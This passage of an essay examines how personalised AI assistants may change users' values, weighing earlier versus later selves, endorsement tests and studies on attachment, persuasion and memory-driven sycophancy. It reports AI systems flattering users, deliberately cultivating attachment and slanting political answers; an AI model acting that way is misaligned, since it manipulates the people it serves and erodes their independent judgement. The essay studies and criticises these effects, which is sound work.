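| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | B | Makes the system less capable, and some harmful influence pays at once |
| Privileged reward | A self the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to say which self is correct |
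| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | B | May allow nothing but inaction |

ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, first rejects any policy that some possible self would rate below having no system at all. From the remaining policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one self without becoming worse for another. Policy A fails because the earlier self rates it below 0.

B does well in this table largely because the example makes it acceptable to everyone. If the attached self found B cold and rated it −1, ParetoUD would reject both policies and leave the user with no assistant. Doing nothing is also the only policy that passes in Bob's case.

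Carroll and colleagues also compare these objectives with existing training methods. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. The usual training of language models on human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. That would help explain why flattering answers get good ratings.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants aim at the preferences they currently infer. If an assistant's answers have changed a user's preferences, updating its model of her each month will make its answers fit her better but won't show whether it has served her well.

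### The earlier self or the later self?

The simplest safeguard is to ask users before the adaptation begins and to stick to their answer. This prevents the user in the political-lean example from approving the slant only because it has changed her values. But it holds people to views they may have good reason to give up. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot built around the initial preferences of a man named Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have questioned them.

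The user's earlier self may also have been influenced already. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the developer first learns his preferences, a system that follows them will keep him one, and will push him back towards conspiracy theories if he begins to doubt them. Asking him again every year might not help, since he would probably give the same answer.

An assistant that follows the user's earlier values can still change the user. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate being a poet once he is one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would turn him into someone who wishes it had not motivated him, and would keep him writing.

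L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) suggests another reason to doubt the earlier self's judgement. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a child. People can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and parenthood may change what they care about, so they can't choose simply by imagining each outcome and asking which they prefer. A new user asked about a close relationship with an assistant could be in a similar position. She may say −5 because she imagines it as embarrassing and has no idea what it would feel like.

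Most adaptations are nothing like becoming a parent. A user who has read a few slanted answers about rent control knows quite well what the next one will be like, but she can't so easily foresee how hundreds of them would affect her.

After the change, the user knows what the experience is like, but she may approve of it only because it changed her. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised this problem in 2019 for Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" standard. As the philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains in *Nudging for changing selves*, they argued that the standard often gives the wrong answer when a nudge leads to an experience that changes a person's values. The person will call the nudge legitimate afterwards, but only because it led her to change her values.

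This shows that the user would have approved whether or not the change was good, so a developer can't cite her approval as independent evidence that it was. Her later self isn't necessarily mistaken, since the reader of French novels also approves because the lessons changed her.

### Giving each self a share

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values. In his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he proposes that a person should use her current beliefs to predict what will happen, but evaluate the outcomes by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value.

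Leaving past selves aside, let w be the weight of the later self in the attachment example. Then:

> value of A = −5 × (1 − w) + 10 × w = 15w − 5, and value of B = 4, so A wins if w is more than 0.6

The totals changed with the number of periods because counting every period equally gives the later self a weight of 0.5 when there is one late period and 0.8 when there are four.

Weighting takes both selves into account, and it lets an assistant teach French to someone who dislikes the drills. But somebody has to choose the weights, as with the parliament of informed selves. This may be tolerable for a man deciding about his own family, since the weights can express how much he cares about his past and future, but a company that chooses the weights for its customers has an interest in the result.

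A company can also alter the values that go into the average. Suppose better methods lead the attached user to value policy A at 25 instead of 10. Her earlier self still values it at −5, but A now wins whenever w is above 0.3. The more the assistant changes her, the less weight the company needs to give her later self. Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* applies his approach to people who steer others' choices, so this is a problem for both his proposal and the endorsement test. One repair would be to limit how much any single self's enthusiasm can count, though the limit would be as disputable as the weights.

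Requiring both selves to agree gives the company no such advantage, because the later self's extra enthusiasm can't cancel the earlier self's objection. But it gives either self a veto. The French lessons would fail this test if the earlier self rated them at −5, however much she later loved Flaubert.

In practice, a user can often avoid that result by looking beyond the next lesson. She may find the drills tedious and still want to become someone who reads French. Philosophers call this a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such preferences directly, but a developer can ask users about them. "Would you like to become more attached to your assistant?" is a different question from "Would you enjoy an assistant that tries to make you attached?", and a user who answers no to the first has given a fairly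 clear reason not to adopt policy A.

### Comparison with an uninfluenced course

A developer might instead ask how the user's values would have developed without the system, and let that version of her judge the personalisation. Carroll and colleagues define influence by a similar comparison, as the difference between how a user's cognitive state develops with the system and how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. For the political-lean user, the judge would be herself at the same age, had she spent the year reading whatever she would have read without the system.

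Without the assistant, she might have got her news from a partisan website and become more extreme than she is now. That version of her would approve of the slanted answers even more readily. People also face plenty of manipulation by advertisers, relatives and politicians as they grow up and change their minds, and using that ordinary development as the comparison treats all of this manipulation as acceptable.

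"Without the system" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the user had no assistant, a rival company's assistant, or the same assistant with personalisation switched off. The endorsement test suggests the last, b(0). A year of using b(0) would still influence her, but comparing the system with it would isolate what the personalisation contributed.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) limits how much a system may change the user's preferences instead of forbidding change. A designer chooses a baseline policy and measures how far the user's expected preferences under the system's policy diverge from those under the baseline. The total divergence over some period must stay within one limit, and the divergence at each step must stay within a smaller one. The appropriate baseline depends on the context. In education, for example, it might be a human tutor, so a system could change pupils' preferences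 as much as good tutors do.

Limits of this sort would catch a system that transformed its users within weeks. But they depend only on how much a person has changed, and a small change can be worse than a large one. A therapist who frees a patient from a lifelong phobia might exceed such a limit, while an assistant that nudged millions of users slightly towards its owner's favourite candidate would stay well within it.

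### Judging how the change came about

The French lessons and the slanted answers seem to differ in how they change the user. The student knows what the lessons are for, can see them working and can stop. The user who gets slanted answers doesn't know that the assistant keeps showing her one side, and her political opinions harden as a result.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) draws a similar distinction for AI systems that learn people's moral preferences. If someone's later answers differ because she has thought more carefully about the information, the system should follow them. Other changes are illegitimate, and the system might do better to ignore them. A developer has to understand the mechanism behind a change to tell which kind it is.

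The political-lean user's new convictions fail this standard on most readings, since she has spent a year without hearing the best arguments against them. There is also a natural way to test them. The developer could give her balanced answers for a month and then ask again. If she still prefers the slant after hearing the other side properly, her approval deserves more respect than it did before. (A month may not undo a year, and she might dismiss the other side's arguments because of what she has come to believe.)

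Attachment is harder to assess because people don't usually become fond of someone by weighing arguments. People consider a friendship legitimate even if it grew out of shared jokes and remembered birthdays. Policy A seems objectionable because the assistant studies which gestures work on this user and repeats them to make her attached. That objection concerns the purpose of the gestures more than their effect on her.

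The personalisation may also change how the user judges the process. After a year of policy A, she may see nothing wrong with an assistant that sets out to make people fond of it. If her later self decides which ways of changing people are acceptable, the test is circular again, because the personalisation may have shaped the values she uses to decide.

Before personalisation begins, a user is better placed to say which methods of influence she would accept than to predict whether she will enjoy the result. She can't know what she would think of rent control after a year of reading, but she can say, "Give me arguments from both sides and I'll accept wherever they take me, but don't try to make me like you." This lets her views change while limiting how the system may change them. Her answer doesn't protect her if she was already under the system's influence when she gave it, and it covers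 only the methods she thought of.

Carroll and colleagues end with a similar choice. An AI system can act only in ways that the user would accept both before and after their values change, and so risk doing very little, or its designers can make disputable judgements about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends and pupils through changes in what they want without a theory of whether the earlier or later preferences should count.

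### How much do assistants change people?

These arguments matter in practice only if assistants change what people value and personalisation adds to the change. In a five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants grew closer to the model whether or not it was personalised. The researchers also asked them, before and after the study, what they considered acceptable in dealings with AI. Acceptance of sharing intimate information with AI rose by an average of 0.744 points on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.468 for having friendships with AI, 0.447 for seeking emotional care from it and 0.17 for seeking its advice.

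Personalisation didn't significantly add to the rise for intimate information. For seeking advice, acceptance ended up lower in both personalised groups than among people whose model had no information about them, so if anything, personalisation made people warier of it.

The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that the conversations caused these rises. People may answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question, or because they guess what the researchers expect. If the conversations did cause the rises, five days was enough to shift a standard that users would apply when judging a system that remembers their secrets. Participants in the three groups also reported similar levels of regret about what they had shared. That is mildly reassuring, but by then they were judging their disclosures by a more relaxed standard than at the start.

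Akbulut and colleagues suggest that developers should plan for users whose attitudes to sharing change, by letting them easily find and delete anything they can no longer endorse having shared. This would help a user who becomes more cautious, but one who has become less cautious would see no reason to delete anything.

The evidence for attachment is stronger. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal numbers to make some versions seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings and confiding in them, and to make others cool and formal.

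In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had talked to these versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such effect on their intentions a month later. Four weeks of relationship-seeking AI had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

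These results complicate the invented example, in which the attached self values policy A at +10. Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking something from wanting it, and 23% of their participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Such a user might press "keep" after reading a full disclosure and still get little pleasure from what she kept. A developer that counted her choice as strong endorsement would be mistaking her habit for evidence of what she values.

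The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a cool one, one more person shows this pattern. That is about 4 in 100, so most of the people who showed it would probably have done so with the cool model too. When relationship-seeking was combined with conversations about personal problems, the figure was one more person in every 11.

Kirk and colleagues also varied whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Participants noticed the memory, but it had no detectable effect on how much they liked the model or on their wellbeing. It shifted their view of the AI slightly from tool towards friend (by 3 points, compared with 14 for relationship-seeking) and made the AI seem more conscious (by 4.5 points, compared with 11). A user who thinks of her assistant as a friend may well judge its warmth more kindly when she learns what triggered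 it, but the researchers didn't test this.

The researchers assigned relationship-seeking at random, so it was not personalisation. An assistant that chose which users to befriend would be personalising, as in the cancellation case. The small effects of memory therefore don't show that personalised warmth would be harmless.

For political opinions, the largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Giving the model information about the person, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect on average. No method of personalising added more than 1 point, whereas telling the model to concentrate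 on facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

Other research suggests the opposite. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and others in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential than unmatched messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues' findings make it less likely that an assistant could use personal details to talk almost anyone into anything. They are less relevant to the political-lean case, where the personal information determines the direction of the persuasion. In the experiments, the researchers chose the direction and the model used personal information to persuade more effectively. Tailoring the arguments may add almost nothing, but persuasion worked without it. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 8 points in one conversation, and in the experiment with a follow-up, 36 to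 42% of the effect remained a month later. Nobody told the political-lean user's assistant to persuade her, so each answer would presumably have a smaller effect, but she reads its answers for a year.

In the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Changing one's mind after hearing more facts seems respectable, but not if many of those facts are wrong.

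None of these studies tested whether using a system led people to endorse it. To do that, a developer could use the same comparison as for softened and standard answers, but first give new users slanted or balanced answers at random for some months before the disclosure. Suppose 60% of those who had received slanted answers then chose the slant, compared with 30% of the others. The slanted answers would have created the extra 30 points of approval, either by changing people's values or by becoming familiar. French lessons would probably also make people more likely to choose French lessons, so the developer would still have to find out how the answers had changed people's minds.

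## Is informed endorsement sufficient, and is it always necessary?

Some users approve of an adaptation because of preferences the system did not shape. For example, a man settled his political views decades before he first used an AI assistant. The assistant infers those views and, as in the political-lean case, gives him one-sided answers about public policy. He reads a full disclosure, compares several of these answers with balanced ones, and says he prefers the one-sided ones because the others irritate him. He isn't missing any facts about the adaptation, and the assistant didn't create his preference. If informed endorsement is sufficient, the assistant may keep giving him one-sided answers.

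### A user who wants one-sided answers

One argument for respecting his choice is that we already accept similar ones. Many people read a newspaper that shares their politics, and people don't blame the newsagent for selling it. This man knows more about how his assistant slants its answers than most readers know about their paper.

Overruling him would also let a technology company decide which opinions he needs to hear, and the company's standard answers may not be neutral either. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because developers typically trained models on the judgements of fewer than 100 paid workers, most of them in the United States. They say one benefit of personalisation is that it can represent more diverse values. On this view, an assistant that doesn't adapt to the man's values may give him answers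 that reflect other people's values.

The endorsement test only determines when an adaptation is acceptable. It doesn't entitle anyone to one, so under the test a company doesn't wrong a user who wants slanted answers by declining to give them. That user also loses little if the assistant slants its answers only on request. OpenAI's Model Spec already lets users request an answer from a particular perspective, and the user could make that a standing request.

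Gârbacea suggests looking at what users want their preferences to be. Many people enjoy agreement but would hate to be stuck in a filter bubble, where they hear only opinions like their own, and an assistant could learn and respect both wishes. This would help when a user's wishes conflict, but not when a user has thought about the bubble and likes being in it.

A stricter view is that an assistant may adapt its style to him as much as he likes, but never its substance. It can be blunt or chatty and can skip the explanations he finds patronising, but it has to leave him with the same understanding of rent control as everyone else. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* describes something close to this as the ideal. Gârbacea also includes factual accuracy among the things that must stay the same for all users, whatever they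 say they want.

The best argument for this view is that the man can't predict when he will need the facts. Next year he may ask the same assistant about rent control because he is thinking of buying a flat to let. He endorsed answers that suit his politics, but he would be furious if one of them cost him his savings. He knew from the disclosure that his answers would be slanted, but not what each one would leave out.

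The rule can't require identical facts for everyone, though, because two users can get different facts without either being misled. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking what colour a football is. If the user spells the word "color", a model may infer that she is American and answer "brown". Someone who writes "colour" probably means the black and white ball.

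It is also not enough for every sentence to be true. Suppose that rent control helps existing tenants stay in their homes and also leads some landlords to stop renting. An answer could describe the first effect at length, never mention the second, and contain no errors. Gârbacea groups emphasis with style and tone, as something that mainly affects the user and is suitable for personalisation, but puts political and other value-laden topics among those that need safeguards. These categories conflict for a one-sided answer about rent control, because it changes the emphasis on a value-laden topic.

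A more practical rule would be to compare what readers learn. A developer could give some people the personalised answer and others the standard one, then ask both groups whether rent control affects the number of homes for rent. If their replies differ, the adaptation has changed the substance, even if every sentence was accurate. The football answers pass this check if each reader learns the colour of the ball she had in mind.

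### Can developers keep style and substance apart?

A rule that protects substance is useful only if developers can follow it, and several recent experiments suggest that this is hard. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

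Each model answered with no context, with a student's actual conversations, and with a memory profile that summarised the student's personality based on those conversations. As a control, the models also answered after long synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the student. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers without context and the percentage-point change with each kind of context.

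| Model | No context | Synthetic conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no clear change | no clear change | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

The largest increase Jain and colleagues report is 45 percentage points (written as "+45%"). With the profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the writer in roughly 75% of answers, up from 30%. The profile described the student's personality and had no bearing on who was right in the dispute, yet it changed the verdict as well as the tone.

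It is less clear that knowledge of the student caused the change. Synthetic conversations also made three of the models more agreeable, so some of the increase may come from the length of the text. The memory profile came with an instruction to respond on the basis of the user's personality, and the researchers think this instruction may have mattered more than the information itself. In the two models they checked, an accurate picture of the student's personality didn't make sycophancy more likely. They also had to build their own memory system because they couldn't test the ones in commercial products.

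GPT 5.1 is an encouraging exception, because neither kind of student information clearly made it more sycophantic. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain says there are many ways to personalise a model without making it too agreeable.

The pattern was different for politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible US government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely the answers matched their views. Giving the models a student's conversations made no clear difference to the ratings on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, students rated its answers about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when it had inferred nothing.

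The prompt asked for "one policy" and let the model choose which. In an example from the survey, one answer about election integrity proposed photo identification at the polls and the other proposed paper ballots. A model could describe either policy accurately and still please a student by choosing the one the student would prefer, so checking individual facts wouldn't reveal the slant.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. It gave 18 models invented memories followed by questions that called for an objective answer. On the 200 sycophancy tests, the median model failed about 98% of the time, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59%.

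These figures don't describe ordinary use. The researchers searched for and kept combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also asked each question three times and counted the test as failed if any answer was bad. A model that gave bad answers 70% of the time would fail about 97% of the tests (1 − 0.3³) if the three attempts were independent. But failures fell substantially when the researchers disabled the memories, so the memories were at least partly responsible.

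The attempted fixes are more informative for developers. One method gave models only the memories that closely resembled the question. At its strictest setting, this cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures on tests that required using a memory from 20% to 97%. An assistant that is safer but no longer takes into account that the user is vegetarian isn't much of an improvement. Prompts that told models to judge each memory's relevance, and not to treat a user's beliefs as facts, achieved a better balance.

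*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* offers some evidence that style and substance can change independently. The researchers gave nine models questions with and without an invented description of the user, and had another model compare each pair of answers. A score of 50% meant that personalisation made no difference. For requests for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. Personalisation made the models gentler but also more willing to tell users that they were looking at the problem the wrong way.

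In debates, by contrast, the substance of the personalised answer was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that personalisation strengthens whatever role the model adopts, so an adviser becomes more probing and a peer more accommodating. In a separate test with one model, ten rounds of argument weakened its position. Access to the opponent's profile didn't significantly speed this up, but arguments based on the opponent's supposed personal experience did.

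All the users in these comparisons were simulated, and a language model did the judging. The researchers also warn that real people may hear warmth and hedging as agreement, even when a careful reading would show that the model disagreed. A developer could therefore keep the substance of the text the same and still leave the reader with a different understanding. The rule about substance needs testing on readers, separately for advice and for argument, each time a developer changes how memory works.

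### What other people lose

A third answer is to let the man who wants one-sided politics have what he wants unless it harms others. Gârbacea limits personalisation in this way, letting behaviour follow the user's preferences when it mainly affects him but not when it affects other people. Jin and colleagues reach a similar result for what they call the echo chamber case, in which a model infers whether the user believes misinformation. They judge that adapting to this may satisfy the user immediately but is bad for society.

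Sometimes the harm falls on one identifiable person other than the user. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict, so the flattery also harmed the other person in the conflict. That person never saw a disclosure, and the endorsement test doesn't take their opinion into account.

One-sided political answers can harm many people slightly. Suppose a million people use the assistant, and each gains 5 units of benefit from receiving such answers, but each person's answers also make public debate slightly worse, which harms every user by 0.00001 units. One person's answers then do 10 units of harm in total, twice what he gains, but he bears almost none of it. Every user could read a perfect disclosure and endorse the answers for himself, yet if all of them got what they endorsed, each would gain 5 units and lose 10.

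The same users might well reject the policy if the developer asked, "Would you want everyone to have an assistant that does this?" The endorsement test as stated does not include that question, because it compares b(i) with b(0) for one person and leaves everyone else's assistant unchanged.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large the real harm is. Uniform answers may also damage public debate. Gârbacea cites a study in which essays that stayed neutral on a contested question became nearly 70% more common after people had used a language model extensively. If everyone hears the same balanced summary, fewer people may argue for a position.

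Personalisation can also make it harder for people to compare what they are shown, even if it makes no one more extreme. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, discuss online advertisements that only their targets can see. When everyone sees the same poster, people can discuss it, complain together and alert a regulator. Someone who sees an advertisement alone can't tell whether others received a better offer or a different claim. Milano and colleagues argue that making consumers more aware doesn't solve this, because even sophisticated consumers are vulnerable in isolation, and that closer monitoring doesn't either, because platforms and regulators lack much of what they would need to know about each person's situation.

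The argument applies quite directly to assistants, and it shows a limit to what any disclosure can do. The man knows how his own answers lean, but not what the assistant tells his neighbours. The comparison with a newspaper also fails here, because his opponents can buy his newspaper and write a reply. To give them a similar chance, a company would have to publish its policies and let outsiders examine samples of what its assistant tells different kinds of people.

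A limit based on harm to others is difficult to apply mainly because nearly every political opinion affects others, at least through voting. A company that treated a user's likely vote as a harm could justify correcting anybody's politics. The limit works best where the harm is concrete and the facts are reasonably clear. For example, an assistant shouldn't tell a user that an infectious disease can't spread, or that his neighbours vote on a different day, whatever the user's preferences.

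For the cases in between, Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control. National or international rules set restrictions that nobody can switch off, companies may add their own, and users choose freely within what remains. The man could then have his one-sided answers only if both the law and the company allowed them. These tiers establish who decides but not what the limits should be, which a 2024 article by Kirk, Vidgen and others leaves open.

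Jin and colleagues suggest that decision-makers ask who benefits and over what period, whether using the information breaks a law such as a ban on discrimination, whether people would accept the practice after a community-wide discussion, and whether users know about it and have consented. The endorsement test resembles only the last question.

A reasonable compromise is to give the man slanted answers only if he asks for them. The assistant should still mention any fact that would change what he thinks rent control does, even if it then argues his side. Requiring people to ask probably also limits the harm to public debate, since far fewer would ask for a slanted answer than would enjoy getting one unprompted. His endorsement counts for a lot, but it isn't sufficient.

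### Adaptations that a user would reject

The "only if" version of the test fails when an adaptation protects someone else. Suppose a man has told his assistant over several weeks how furious he is with his former girlfriend. He now asks it to work out where she is staying from her holiday photographs. The assistant helps most people identify places in photographs, but it refuses him because it remembers what he has said about her. He would reject this adaptation however well the company explained it, but his objection is not a reason to drop it.

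Protections for children are harder to justify in this way, because they mainly limit users for their own good. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT. The system uses signals such as the age of an account and the times of day it is used to estimate whether it belongs to someone under 18. ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play for accounts classified as under 18. Adults who are wrongly classified can verify their age, for example with a selfie.

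This is personalisation based on an inference, and plenty of 15-year-olds would reject it after reading a full disclosure. It is simpler to accept that a teenager's endorsement isn't necessary than to defend the "only if" version by saying that he will approve when he is 30. He might not, and his later approval would raise the usual problems about which self should judge. We don't let children decide for themselves whether they can buy alcohol, however well they understand the effects.

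Adults whom the system mistakes for children have a better complaint. They lose access to material they are entitled to see, and must give the company more personal information to correct its mistake. Many of them might still approve of the policy while objecting to how it treated them. It is worth asking them whether they do, because they bear this burden for the sake of other people's children. The company can also reduce the burden by correcting mistakes quickly and deleting the selfie afterwards.

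A similar problem arises with adults who show signs of a suicidal crisis, because they may not want an assistant to act on those signs. Since January 2026, a California law has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. An assistant may also become more cautious for the rest of the conversation and withhold information that it would give somebody else.

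How strongly a system responds when it flags a user should depend on how often its flags are wrong. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector checks 100,000 users, 150 of whom are at risk. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 135 people who are at risk and about 1,000 who aren't, so only about one in eight flagged people will be at risk.

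A kind sentence and the number of a helpline would do the other seven very little harm, and most would probably forgive the mistake. Calling the police to their homes would be a serious intrusion and could be dangerous. Accurately predicting that a user would object is therefore useful even when the objection isn't decisive, because it helps the developer judge how badly a mistake would affect the user.

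### Paternalism and users who can't judge well

Paternalism means overriding a person's choices for his own good. People object to it because it treats an adult as unfit to run his own life, even if whoever overrides his choice is right about what would benefit him. This objection doesn't apply to refusing the man looking for his former girlfriend, since the refusal is for her sake, and it has much less force against protecting children.

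John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism but allowed exceptions in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, others may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger, Mill thinks they should do no more than warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated to think properly.

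On this view, an assistant may slow down a person in crisis while it is unclear whether they can think properly. It would need a much stronger reason to keep obstructing a settled decision by someone who can think properly. A temporary intervention is easier to defend because a suicidal crisis often passes and death can't be undone.

The softened-risk case doesn't qualify for Mill's exception. The patient is frightened, as most people are before an operation, but fear alone doesn't make him unable to decide. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions. Capacity depends on whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. It is judged separately for each decision, and an unwise choice doesn't prove that someone lacks it. An assistant can learn almost nothing about the patient's capacity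 from three anxious questions about complications. Withholding the figure for his own good, when he would object if he knew, is the sort of paternalism that critics have in mind.

Some users have trouble judging an adaptation. A woman with dementia may not be able to follow a disclosure, or may forget it before she answers. Her informed endorsement can't be necessary, because the assistant could then never simplify anything for her. What she said earlier in life and how she responds now are still evidence of what suits her. If simpler answers visibly upset her, the assistant should stop simplifying them, even though she can't explain her objection.

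People whose judgement is sometimes impaired can decide in advance how an assistant should respond when it is. Someone with bipolar disorder might ask his assistant, while he is well, to question large purchases and suggest waiting a day if he starts sending it business plans at four in the morning. During a manic episode he may reject this, but his earlier endorsement was better informed because he knew from experience what happens when he spends his savings. That endorsement covers only what he asked for, so the assistant can ask him to wait a day but shouldn't contact his bank.

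Other users have no such arrangement and don't believe anything is wrong. Jain and colleagues cite press reports of a man who talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours and became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. He might well have rejected a less agreeable assistant. But if memories of earlier conversations are making the assistant agree with him, it can stop using them and answer him as it would a stranger. This returns him to b(0), and a company doesn't need his endorsement to withhold an adaptation. The company would need a separate justification only if it went further, for instance by treating everything he said from then on as a symptom.

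### Where the user's verdict decides

These cases limit where the endorsement test works as originally stated. The user's informed verdict should settle the matter when an adaptation mainly affects him, leaves him with an accurate understanding and concerns a decision he is able to make. The company may then use an adaptation he endorses, even if others think he is making a mistake, and should stop using one he rejects, even if he would be better off with it.

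A user can have an accurate understanding without hearing everything. A patient who has chosen not to know his complication rate, and knows that a figure is missing, isn't deceived. But a man who gets one-sided answers about rent control is likely to form a false picture of what the policy does and vote based on it.

Outside this area, endorsement is one consideration among several. A company can override a user's endorsement or rejection to protect other people. It can also override his endorsement to avoid misleading him, or his rejection to protect him from serious harm when he can't judge the danger himself. In that last case, the company should use the mildest measure likely to work, tell him about it once that is safe, and give him a way to challenge the inference.

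Exceptions that make money deserve much more suspicion. In the cancellation case, if customers would reject the extra warmth once they knew what triggered it, the company has no grounds for overriding them, even if it says that they are lonely and the warmth is for their own good. They are adults deciding whether to pay for a product, and nothing suggests that they are unable to do so.
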